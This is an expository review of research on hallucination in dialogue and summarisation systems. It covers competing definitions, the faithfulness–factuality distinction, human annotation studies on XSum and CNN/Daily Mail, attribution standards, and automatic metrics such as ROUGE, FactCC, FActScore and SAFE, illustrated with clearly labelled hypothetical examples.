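# Hallucination in neural dialogue and text generation: research on factual accuracy, and how it differs from research on expressed doubt

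## Models that generate text, and the two questions asked about their errors

Programs that converse, summarise documents and answer questions sometimes produce statements that are false or that their source document does not support. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations. One example is from BlenderBot, an English-language chatbot that Facebook's AI researchers built for casual conversation. Asked which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone, it answered, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material" (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*).

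The answer is false, since a kilogram of anything weighs a kilogram. It also gives a reason and expresses no doubt, so a reader who did not know better would have no cue to check it. Many researchers ask how such a system could be right more often, for instance by training it on better text or giving it documents to draw on. A different question, which got far less attention in 2020, is how the system could show that it might be wrong. Mielke and colleagues took up this second question, and state that they want to bring a chatbot's expressed confidence into line with its correctness "rather than increase that correctness". "I'm not sure, but I think feathers" would come closer to their aim than BlenderBot's answer, though it is just as wrong about the weights. "They weigh the same" would be better still, but getting this one answer right would not settle how the system words its later mistakes.

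### How a language model produces text

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) defines a language model broadly, as any computer program that takes in or produces sentences of ordinary language. BlenderBot, ChatGPT and their successors are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The version of BlenderBot that produced the feathers answer has 2.7 billion parameters.

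Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A selection rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the network computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. The loop runs until the rule picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

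P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token of the reply, and the vertical bar means "given". The user's question comes before x₁, so every factor depends on it too.

Each token a model chooses becomes part of the input for the next. After "Feathers, because", the likely continuations are reasons why feathers are heavier, and no true ones exist. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors "snowball" as later text elaborates on a flawed start. Recent models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and later text sometimes corrects earlier text, but they still generate every token by the same process.

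None of these steps checks whether the sentence is true. The probabilities reflect how people write, so a fluent continuation resembles what people have written in similar places. It is often also true, because people usually state facts like the capital of France correctly. But it can be false where the training text rarely mentions a fact or repeats a popular mistake. The feathers riddle probably goes wrong for another reason. It has the form of an ordinary "which is heavier?" question, and the answer to most such questions is one of the two objects. Glassner's *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always* calls all chatbot output hallucination because the same process produces true and false sentences. That is a fair account of the mechanism, but it leaves no separate term for the false sentences, which readers need to catch.

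Fluency also makes those sentences harder to catch. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) contrasts current systems with older n-gram models, which worked from counts of short word sequences and often produced nonsense that readers noticed at once.

The probabilities come from training, which for current chatbots usually has three stages. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network and repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. BlenderBot was pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, so it learned how people there reply to one another, whether or not what they said was true. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller collection that suits the job, which for BlenderBot was a set of conversational tasks called Blended Skill Talk. Reinforcement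 learning, which became standard in chatbots only later, works on whole answers. The model generates answers, a person or another program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scorer favours confident answers, the model gives more of them, including wrong ones.

Training sets the probability of each token, and a separate rule chooses among them. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature (T) has sharpened or flattened them. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. Because the draw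 is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries, and researchers use how often an answer recurs as a rough measure of the model's internal confidence in it. An answer that comes back nine times in ten has a high probability under the model, but it may still be wrong.

BlenderBot used beam search, which keeps several candidate replies in parallel and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Its recommended settings also required replies of at least 20 tokens, which, as Mielke and colleagues point out, ruled out a bare "I don't know". So when a chatbot never admits ignorance, the cause may be a setting rather than something the network learned.

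### Three tasks, and what retrieval adds

Most experiments on these errors use summarisation, conversation or closed-book question answering. These tasks differ mainly in what a checker can compare the output with.

A summarisation program receives an article and produces a shorter text. Extractive systems copy the article's most important sentences, while abstractive systems write new ones, which gives them more room for error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations. A reader can catch this error using only the article.

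Conversation is less tied to a source text. Sometimes the system has a document or a few sentences of background to work from, but BlenderBot had only the conversation so far and whatever its parameters stored. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give an example in which the background sentence names the tennis players Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray, and the system replies, "I like Roger Nadal the most!" They also say that researchers tolerate more unsupported content in conversation than in summaries, because users want a chatbot to be engaging as well as faithful to its source. For much small talk, there are no facts to check it against. Mielke and colleagues mention chatbots that share their opinions on tacos or describe life as the owner of two dogs.

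In closed-book question answering, the model gets a short factual question without a document and has to answer from its parameters, so the score reflects what the network has stored, not how well it handles a text. Mielke and colleagues made such a test from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, by deleting its evidence documents. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami, citing his novels on alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, but Murakami does write novels on those themes. The model's sentence therefore contains both a false claim and a true one, and a checker who marks whole answers won't separate the two.

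Retrieval turns a closed-book question into an open-book one. A search component finds relevant passages, on the web or in a chosen collection, and the program adds them to the input before the network computes its first token, leaving the parameters unchanged. The passages can supply facts that are newer than the training text or too rare for the network to have learned, and the reader can check the answer against them. Researchers call writing from any supplied material "grounded generation".

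Retrieving passages helps, but the model can still make errors because the passages only shift the probabilities of the next token. In an example invented by Liu and colleagues, the retrieved page describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film with no real capital, but the model still outputs the name of a capital. Real systems had the same problem. In 2020, Mielke and colleagues judged the success of earlier attempts to condition chatbots on a knowledge base "only partial". The search can also go wrong before the model generates any text. Alansari and Luqman note that when a system draws on several sources, those sources may conflict.

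### The word "hallucination"

Ji and colleagues trace the first technical use of "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a mostly positive sense and meant filling in plausible detail, for instance when sharpening a low-resolution picture. Liu and colleagues trace the negative sense to machine translation research by Lee and colleagues in the late 2010s, which found that small changes to an input sentence could produce a translation unrelated to it. Such failures are uncommon. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) places them at the extreme end of translation errors and describes them as much rarer than hallucinations in summaries and generated answers.

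Summarisation researchers adopted the word "hallucination" for a passage in a summary that the source article does not support. The passage may contradict the article (an intrinsic hallucination) or add information to it (an extrinsic one). Under the definition that Maynez and colleagues gave in 2020, an unsupported passage counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

People often ask general-purpose models such as ChatGPT questions without supplying a document, so the answers can be checked only against facts about the world. Ji and colleagues' 2022 survey still defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Liu and colleagues observe that the survey itself, and many papers after it, extended "source" to include knowledge bases and general knowledge. By 2025, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) described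 hallucination in large language models as a matter of factual accuracy across all tasks. The older senses remained in use, however. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use. If a developer announces that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", to borrow Liu and colleagues' example, the figure means little to readers who don't know which sense of the word the developer is using.

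Other critics object to the metaphor. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a text generator does not perceive anything. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why “Hallucination”?* argues that the word brings ideas of intention and consciousness into an already unclear subject. According to the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025), Annette Gerstenberg considers the usage misleading and potentially stigmatising. United Nations University argues that the term also shifts blame from the companies that build a system to the system itself, and draws attention away from poor training data and missing fact-checks.

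The usual replacements for "hallucination" are "confabulation" and "fabrication". Confabulation is a clinical term for the false memories or stories that some patients produce to fill a gap, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the term's advantages, including that it does not imply that software has sensory experiences, but concedes that it is also an analogy from psychiatry. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication", which is not a clinical term but can suggest deliberate invention. They keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" only for an error that persists however one rephrases the question. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even figuratively, and that the human mind is the wrong comparison.

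Disagreement about confidence matters more for the two questions that the feathers answer raises. If BlenderBot had replied "I'm not sure, but maybe feathers", the reply would still be a hallucination under a definition based only on false content. Kim and colleagues would not count it, because they use the word only for errors expressed without doubt. Their usage is in the minority so far. Of the 91 papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 reported that their own work had done so. The survey is small, and authors who respond may care about definitions more than most. If the pattern holds more widely, though, many published hallucination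 rates do not distinguish hedged mistakes from confident ones.

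## Unsupported by the source, or false about the world

A summary can misreport its article without misdescribing the world, or the reverse. Researchers who separate these errors call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the facts of the world "factuality". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used the terms this way in their study of news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and Ji and colleagues adopted the same meanings in their survey. Ji and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues, who built a tool for correcting summaries, instead treated the source text as the "fact", so in their usage a factual summary is a faithful one. Readers of this literature therefore need to check whether "factual" means agreement with the source or with the world.

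### One article and four summary sentences

Suppose a local newspaper prints the following: "Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library, which opened in 1962. The council leader, Ann Petrie, said the closure would save £80,000 a year." Suppose also that the reporter got the date wrong, since the library opened in 1926, and that Petrie has led the council since 2019, which the article does not mention. A summariser might produce any of these sentences:

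| | True about the world | False about the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The article supports it** | The council voted to close the library. | The library opened in 1962. |
| **The article does not support it** | Ann Petrie has led the council since 2019. | The council voted to keep the library open. |

Someone who checks the sentences against the article will accept the top row, while someone who checks them against the town's records will accept the left column, so the two will disagree about half of the sentences. The sentence about 1962 is faithful to the article but false, and comparing it with the article won't reveal the mistake because the summariser reproduced its source correctly. The sentence about Petrie is true, but a reader who has only the article cannot confirm it.

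Both sentences in the bottom row are unfaithful. "The council voted to keep the library open" is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. The sentence about Petrie's years in office is extrinsic, which Ji and colleagues define as neither supported nor contradicted by the source. A sentence with either label can be true or false. "The building will become a hotel" would be extrinsic and false if nobody had planned a hotel. A summary that gave the correct opening date, 1926, would be intrinsic and true, because the article gives the wrong date.

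*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests developed mainly at Meta, gives a similar example. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues count this as an intrinsic hallucination, which seems right because the user asked what the document said. If the user had wanted to know where the Games were actually held, Paris would be the better answer. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers settle such cases in advance by stating which reference world they are judging against, which inputs the model could see, and which of these takes priority in a conflict.

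Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations slightly differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material in the document, and extrinsic if it adds material that isn't there. They don't count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. One article they examine reports that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London, and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system summarised it with the words "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues classify this as intrinsic because both the man and the office appear in the article, although they say only that the article doesn't confirm he had been mayor. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, a checker could reasonably call the same phrase extrinsic. Intrinsic and extrinsic rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

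### How often news summaries add to their article

Maynez and colleagues wanted to know how often summarisers produce unsupported content, and how much of that content is true. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the one-sentence summary the journalist wrote to introduce it. They chose XSum partly because single sentences are easier to annotate, and partly because a system cannot do well on it by copying a sentence from the article. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set.

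The full human study included four systems and the journalists' own sentences. PTGEN is a recurrent network that can both copy words from the article and generate its own. TConvS2S is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics. TranS2S and BERTS2S share one transformer design, the type of network behind current chatbots, but only BERTS2S started from the parameters of BERT, a pretrained network. The researchers left out a fifth system, a version of GPT, because it scored poorly on automatic measures.

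Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic, under strict instructions to ignore how good the summary was otherwise. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in it. Their word-by-word agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 across systems.

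| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic, and summary judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not assessed |

*All figures are shares of the 500 summaries by each writer.*

More than 70% of each system's one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and most of these were extrinsic. The journalists' own sentences contained unsupported material about as often, because a journalist who has reported a story often puts facts into the introduction that the rest of the article never repeats. The researchers presumed that these additions were true and did not check them. Every system in the study learned from such examples, which train a network to put names, dates and places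 into a summary whether or not the article contains them. The network has much less information to draw on than the reporter had.

To check whether the summaries were true, annotators looked again at 1,869 system summaries with marked hallucinations, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. They were told to judge a summary true only if they found evidence for all of its information. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their figures support this for the four systems together, where about 94% of the summaries with extrinsic content were not judged true. For BERTS2S alone the share is just under 90%, slightly below the paper's claim, because the paper's "factual" percentages are shares of all 500 summaries, not just the hallucinated ones.

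A summary counted as "erroneous" unless all three annotators agreed that all of it was true, so one false detail was enough to fail a summary whose other additions were correct. For example, the GPT system's summary of the Goldsmith article correctly added the year of the election, 2016, which the article omits. But it also mentioned a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, so Maynez and colleagues treat the summary as not factual.

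### Additions that are true

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) judged each added detail separately and got very different results. In one of their examples, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His first name and office are correct, but neither is in the article.

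They took 800 XSum summaries by BART, a later pretrained network, and extracted 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers. Two authors and three graduate students looked each one up. The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and not true, and 1.9% misused something from the article. So 51% of the 862 unsupported entities were true. The real share may be a little higher, since the annotators marked an entity as not factual whenever they found no evidence either way.

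This doesn't contradict the 94% failure rate in the earlier study. A sentence with a correct title and a false event fails as a whole under Maynez and colleagues' rule, while under Cao and colleagues' rule it contributes one true entity, and the event may not enter the count at all because it is not an entity. BART is probably also better than the systems of the earlier study at supplying correct background. The two papers don't allow anyone to separate these effects. (Cao and colleagues cite the earlier study as finding hallucinations in 64.1% of the BERT-based system's summaries, but that is the extrinsic figure alone, and the total is 73.1%.)

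Much of the correct background seems to come from earlier BBC coverage. Cao and colleagues trained one model on XSum and another on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the true additions. Many additions were likely only under the XSum model. Where the gap was widest, the added entity appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training articles, and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN and Daily Mail ones. Details that a network learns this way can go out of date. Juncker left the Commission presidency in 2019, and a summariser that adds background from its training data could still call him president when summarising a later article.

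Researchers disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is a defect. Maynez and colleagues would accept it if it improves the summary, and give the example of sports reports, where knowledge of the game adds context. Cao and colleagues argue that such background helps readers understand a summary. Others have developed methods to reduce all unsupported content, true or not. Ji and colleagues report that in most of the literature, researchers treat extrinsic content with caution because they cannot verify it from the source.

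The cautious side has the better case for automatic summaries, at least at the error rates above. True and false additions read equally well, so a reader who sees an unfamiliar name in one of BART's summaries can only assume it is about as likely to be right as wrong. Whether a true addition does harm also depends on the summary's purpose. A politician's correct title is harmless in a news digest, but a true general statement about an illness, added to a summary of a patient's notes, could mislead a doctor who assumes it came from the notes.

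### Attribution to an identified source

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a definition that avoids any judgment of truth. They call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence from a system meets the standard if all of the following hold:

1. The system supplies a source passage P along with the sentence.
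2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its meaning in context amounts to a statement that a reader could understand alone, given only the time at which the system produced it.
4. An ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P," followed by that statement, is correct.

The third condition is needed because many chatbot replies make sense only as part of a conversation. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Out of context, "he" could be anyone, so the statement to test is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this statement, although it doesn't state his age.

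In the library example, "According to the article, the library opened in 1962" is correct, so the sentence is attributable even though the date is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate check. AIS also doesn't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination, since a contradiction and an addition both fail the fourth condition. An annotator answers yes or no and doesn't need to search the web.

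To see whether people could apply the definition, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators, five of whom judged each output. The annotators first decided, without seeing the source, whether the text was interpretable, because a reader who has the source tends to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out. They then compared the text with the source. In one test of multi-turn question answering, they could attribute 87% to 88% of a fine-tuned model's interpretable answers to the relevant passage when the model had received it. The figure was 22% to 25% when the same kind of model had to answer without the passage, though some of the answers they could not attribute may well have been true.

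A second test, on CNN and Daily Mail articles, found far fewer unsupported summaries than the XSum study. Among the interpretable summaries, 99.4% from a purely extractive system were attributable, 87.2% from an abstractive one, and 97.8% from a pointer-generator network, the same design as PTGEN. On XSum, three annotators agreed on a hallucination in 75.3% of PTGEN's summaries. The protocols differ, since Rashkin and colleagues took a majority vote and excluded the 10% of summaries that annotators found uninterpretable, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, a pointer-generator network can do well by copying. Maynez and colleagues argue that a problem found in one-sentence summaries must also exist in longer ones, which need more inference. They are probably right that it exists there, but their rate of over 70% depends heavily on the XSum task.

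The human-written summaries did poorly again, with only 54.1% of the interpretable CNN and Daily Mail references rated attributable. Some seem to draw on a headline or picture that accompanied the article, or on what a sports reader would already know.

### Where the definitions are hard to apply

**Outdated facts.** Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training text ends in September 2023. A user asks in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers with Tokyo in 2021. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They would call it a failure of factuality, which needs a different remedy. Newer information would fix this answer, while a model that invents things needs to abstain more often. Under AIS, a statement is judged as of the time it is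 made. A page from 2022 does not support a claim about which Games were the latest in December 2024, so a strict annotator should reject the answer if that page is its source.

**Opinions and invented personas.** In Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between paid volunteers, one person chats with the help of sentences from Wikipedia. In one exchange, the partner mentions growing up in Kentucky, and the reply begins, "my parents are from kentucky!" The Wikipedia sentence contains nothing about anyone's parents. Annotators could attribute only 15.6% of the interpretable human replies in this collection to the sentence provided, compared with 92.4% of replies from a model trained to stay close to it. Rashkin and colleagues say that strict attribution can conflict with what people want from small talk, and leave open how to evaluate a system that both informs and entertains.

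Some chatbots are given a persona as a source, in the form of a short list of statements such as "I am a high school teacher". A reply about marking homework is faithful to that list and one about working as a pilot contradicts it, but both are false about the program itself. A chatbot without a list can still contradict its own earlier replies, which Ji and colleagues treat as a form of intrinsic hallucination. Opinions such as "tacos are the best food" can't be checked by looking them up. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), the status of generated content depends on the task and the expected scope of the output. Alansari and Luqman distinguish creative writing, which someone wanted, from hallucination, which neither the designer nor the user intended. By that test, a persona written by the developers is not hallucination, but it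 is less clear how to classify a childhood that a chatbot improvises when a user sincerely asks about its past.

A checker must decide what a claim means before testing it. AIS sets uninterpretable text aside instead of counting it as false, but people disagree about what is interpretable. On 50 news summaries, the annotators and two expert judges agreed about this 60% of the time, which is no better than chance (a chance-corrected score of −0.04). They agreed on attribution 86% of the time. Names can also be ambiguous. One answer about the charity work of "john mayer" came with a passage that refers only to "mayer". Annotators accepted the passage as support, but the experts did not, because it could in principle be about another Mayer.

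**Contested claims.** Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it. This spares annotators from settling political or scientific disputes, but it is very lenient towards models trained on the web, where popular errors have plenty of support. AIS is lenient in another way, because "The reform cut crime" passes if the supplied source is a ministry's press release that makes this claim, even if every independent study disagrees. The reader can at least see from the press release who is making the claim.

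When a question comes without a document, many researchers treat general knowledge as the source, so faithfulness and factuality become the same thing. Under AIS, an answer without a passage fails the first condition, even if it correctly names the capital of France. Bang and colleagues instead treat the training data as the source, and redefine an extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with it.

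Their definition fits one important kind of failure well. When asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, a model describes the shop's unique collection of novels when it should have recognised that it had no information. But outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues ask about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and about things that do not exist. The definition also has the odd result that BlenderBot's false answer about the feathers may or may not be a hallucination, depending on whether somebody on Reddit had made the same mistake.

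### Later classifications

Two surveys from 2023 tried to adapt the older categories to general-purpose models. Zhang and colleagues divided hallucinations into those that conflict with the user's input, with the model's earlier output, and with established facts. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) still uses this scheme, but also divides the fact-conflicting errors by whether the model repeats the same false answer when sampled again. It calls the repeated errors "stubborn" and points out that methods that look for inconsistent answers cannot catch them.

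Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into two main categories, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality covers contradictions of known facts and fabrications that nobody can verify. Faithfulness covers departures from the user's instructions, the supplied context, and the model's own logic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both categories. The scheme covers more kinds of failure than earlier ones, but it stretches the meaning of "hallucination." In Alansari and Luqman's example, a user asks for an Arabic translation of a passage on plastic pollution and gets an English sentence, "Plastic is commonly found in the ocean." The sentence is true, and most people would say the model ignored the request.

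*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that dividing errors into factuality and faithfulness confuses where an error comes from with the standard for judging it. It returns to the older terms, using "intrinsic" for failures to follow the input and "extrinsic" for failures to recall what the model had learned. Bang and colleagues also return to these terms, because neither 2023 survey addresses whether an answer agrees with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues, and tests separately for errors against a supplied passage and errors against training data.

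As a result, "extrinsic" now has two meanings. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines them, defining extrinsic content as inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input. But content can meet one condition without meeting the other. If a summariser learned from its training text that Ann Petrie has led Harwick council since 2019, and added this to its summary, the sentence would be an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition but not under Bang and colleagues'. These schemes also classify an error by what it conflicts with, whereas Kim and colleagues would first ask whether the model expressed any doubt.

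## How factual error in generated text is measured

Maynez and colleagues had annotators read thousands of summaries. Developers can't repeat that for each of the many model versions they want to compare, so researchers rely largely on automatic scores. The standard one for summaries is ROUGE, but a summary that names the wrong person can still score highly on it.

### Word overlap

ROUGE compares a system's summary with a reference summary written by a person. According to *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020), ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

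Suppose the reference summary of the Harwick library article is "Harwick council leader Ann Petrie said the closure would save £80,000 a year." One system writes the same sentence but calls her Ann Mercer. Another writes, "Shutting the library will cut annual costs by £80,000, according to Ann Petrie." All three sentences have 13 words, so each score is the share of words or word pairs that match the reference.

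| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Correct paraphrase | 31% | 8% | 15% |

The wrong surname is one mismatch in 13, and it would cost no more than a wrong "the". (Knowledge F1, a score for chatbots that draw on a document, also counts shared words.)

*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020) notes that ROUGE correlates well with how informative a news summary is, but that critics have found it correlates poorly with factual consistency. The researchers corrected facts in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that a system called Bottom-up had generated. Their most successful method raised the summaries' scores on two checks of factual consistency, from 70.58 to 74.15 on one based on question answering and from 73.66 to 76.60 on one that used a trained classifier, while ROUGE-1 fell slightly, from 41.24 to 41.13.

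The reference summaries in XSum, which journalists wrote, also often contain details that the article does not support. A system that guesses such a detail correctly gains ROUGE points.

### Comparing a summary with its article

Newer checks test faithfulness by comparing the summary with the source article. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) groups them into entailment classifiers and question-answering checks.

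A text entails a sentence if someone who accepts the text should also accept the sentence. An entailment classifier is a network that receives both and outputs a label such as "consistent" or "inconsistent". To train one, researchers need many examples of unfaithful sentences, which are expensive to collect. Kryściński and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, made theirs automatically. They built a classifier called FactCC as follows:

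1. Pick a sentence at random from a news article. The article supports it, since it comes from there.
2. Translate the sentence into another language and back. This usually gives a paraphrase with the same meaning, which gets the label "consistent".
3. Corrupt the sentence by negating it, or by swapping a name, number or pronoun for a different one. This version gets the label "inconsistent".
4. Fine-tune BERT to tell the two kinds apart.

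The process produced 1,003,355 training examples, of which 50.2% were inconsistent. FactCC clearly outperformed classifiers trained on two existing datasets, one for entailment and one for fact-checking. Kryściński and colleagues suggest that neural summarisers make specific kinds of mistakes that those datasets don't contain.

FactCC is limited for the same reason. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) notes that it is hard to simulate every type of error. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), each replacement name or number in FactCC's corrupted sentences comes from the same article. The corrupted sentences therefore misuse the article's content without adding to it, whereas most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found were additions. The 2022 survey also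 reports that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries, where readers most need a check. Later classifiers used sentence structure, for example by extracting statements of who did what.

A question-answering check starts with a detail from the summary, such as "Ann Mercer". One program generates a question to which that detail is the answer: "Who said the closure would save £80,000 a year?" A second program answers the question from the article and returns "Ann Petrie". The answers differ, so the summary loses marks. The correct paraphrase above would pass, because its wording doesn't matter as long as the answers match. *Multi-Fact Correction* reports that developers of such checks found that they correlated more closely with human judgments than FactCC did. But a mistake in writing the question, answering it or comparing the answers can produce a false verdict, and the check misses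 any error it generates no question about.

### Checking one claim at a time

A chatbot that writes a biography from memory has no article to compare it with, and one sentence may contain both true and false details. Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore score the claims instead of the whole text. A program splits the text into atomic claims, and another checks whether a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, supports each one. The score for a text is:

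supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts to which it responds.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Ann Petrie is a British politician who was born in Leeds in 1968. She trained as a solicitor, joined Harwick council in 2011 and has led it since 2019." The source gives her birthplace as York and does not mention her training, but confirms the rest.

| Atomic claim | Supported? |
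|---|---|
| Ann Petrie is British. | Yes |
| Ann Petrie is a politician. | Yes |
| Ann Petrie was born in Leeds. | No |
| Ann Petrie was born in 1968. | Yes |
| Ann Petrie trained as a solicitor. | No |
| Ann Petrie joined Harwick council in 2011. | Yes |
| Ann Petrie leads Harwick council. | Yes |
| Ann Petrie became leader in 2019. | Yes |

The source supports six of the eight claims, so the biography scores 75%. The two unsupported claims lower the score equally, although the one about Leeds contradicts the source and the one about her training may well be true. The score also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. If it had kept "British politician" as one claim, the score would have been five out of seven, or 71%.

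*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version of the method, lists the assumptions behind it. The method assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim counts equally. Because of the equal weighting, a false statement that Petrie had been convicted of fraud would lower the score no more than a wrong birth year.

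Suppose another chatbot writes only, "Ann Petrie is a British politician." Both of its claims are correct, so it scores 100%, although it leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. FActScore measures precision, the share of what the model wrote that is supported, but not recall, the share of what the model should have written that it did write. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more often.

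Recall is hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in a biography. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which its developers published in 2024 with a set of prompts called LongFact, gets round this by fixing a number, K, of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. A language model splits the answer into claims, sends search queries to Google for each, and decides from the results whether the claim is supported. If S claims are supported and N are not:

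precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of its two parts is low. Applied to the two biographies, it gives:

| | Precision | F1@8 | F1@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long biography | 75% | 75% | 86% |
| Short biography | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The long biography is much better if readers want eight facts, but the short one is if they want two. The right K can't be determined from the texts alone. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of 73.5, which suggests that its answers contained too few facts.

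People who use SAFE often change parts of it. In *FactAlign* (2024), researchers searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money, and set K at 100. Their counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. They judged the effect of the change to be very small, but the agreement is weaker on errors, which are what most readers of the score care about. As in SAFE, they also added an instruction to every prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. This makes models easier to compare, but the test then gives little information about how much a model would write without the instruction.

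Neither FActScore nor F1@K accounts for expressed doubt. If the chatbot had written "I think she trained as a solicitor", a program that drops "I think" when splitting the text into claims would produce the same unsupported claim as before.

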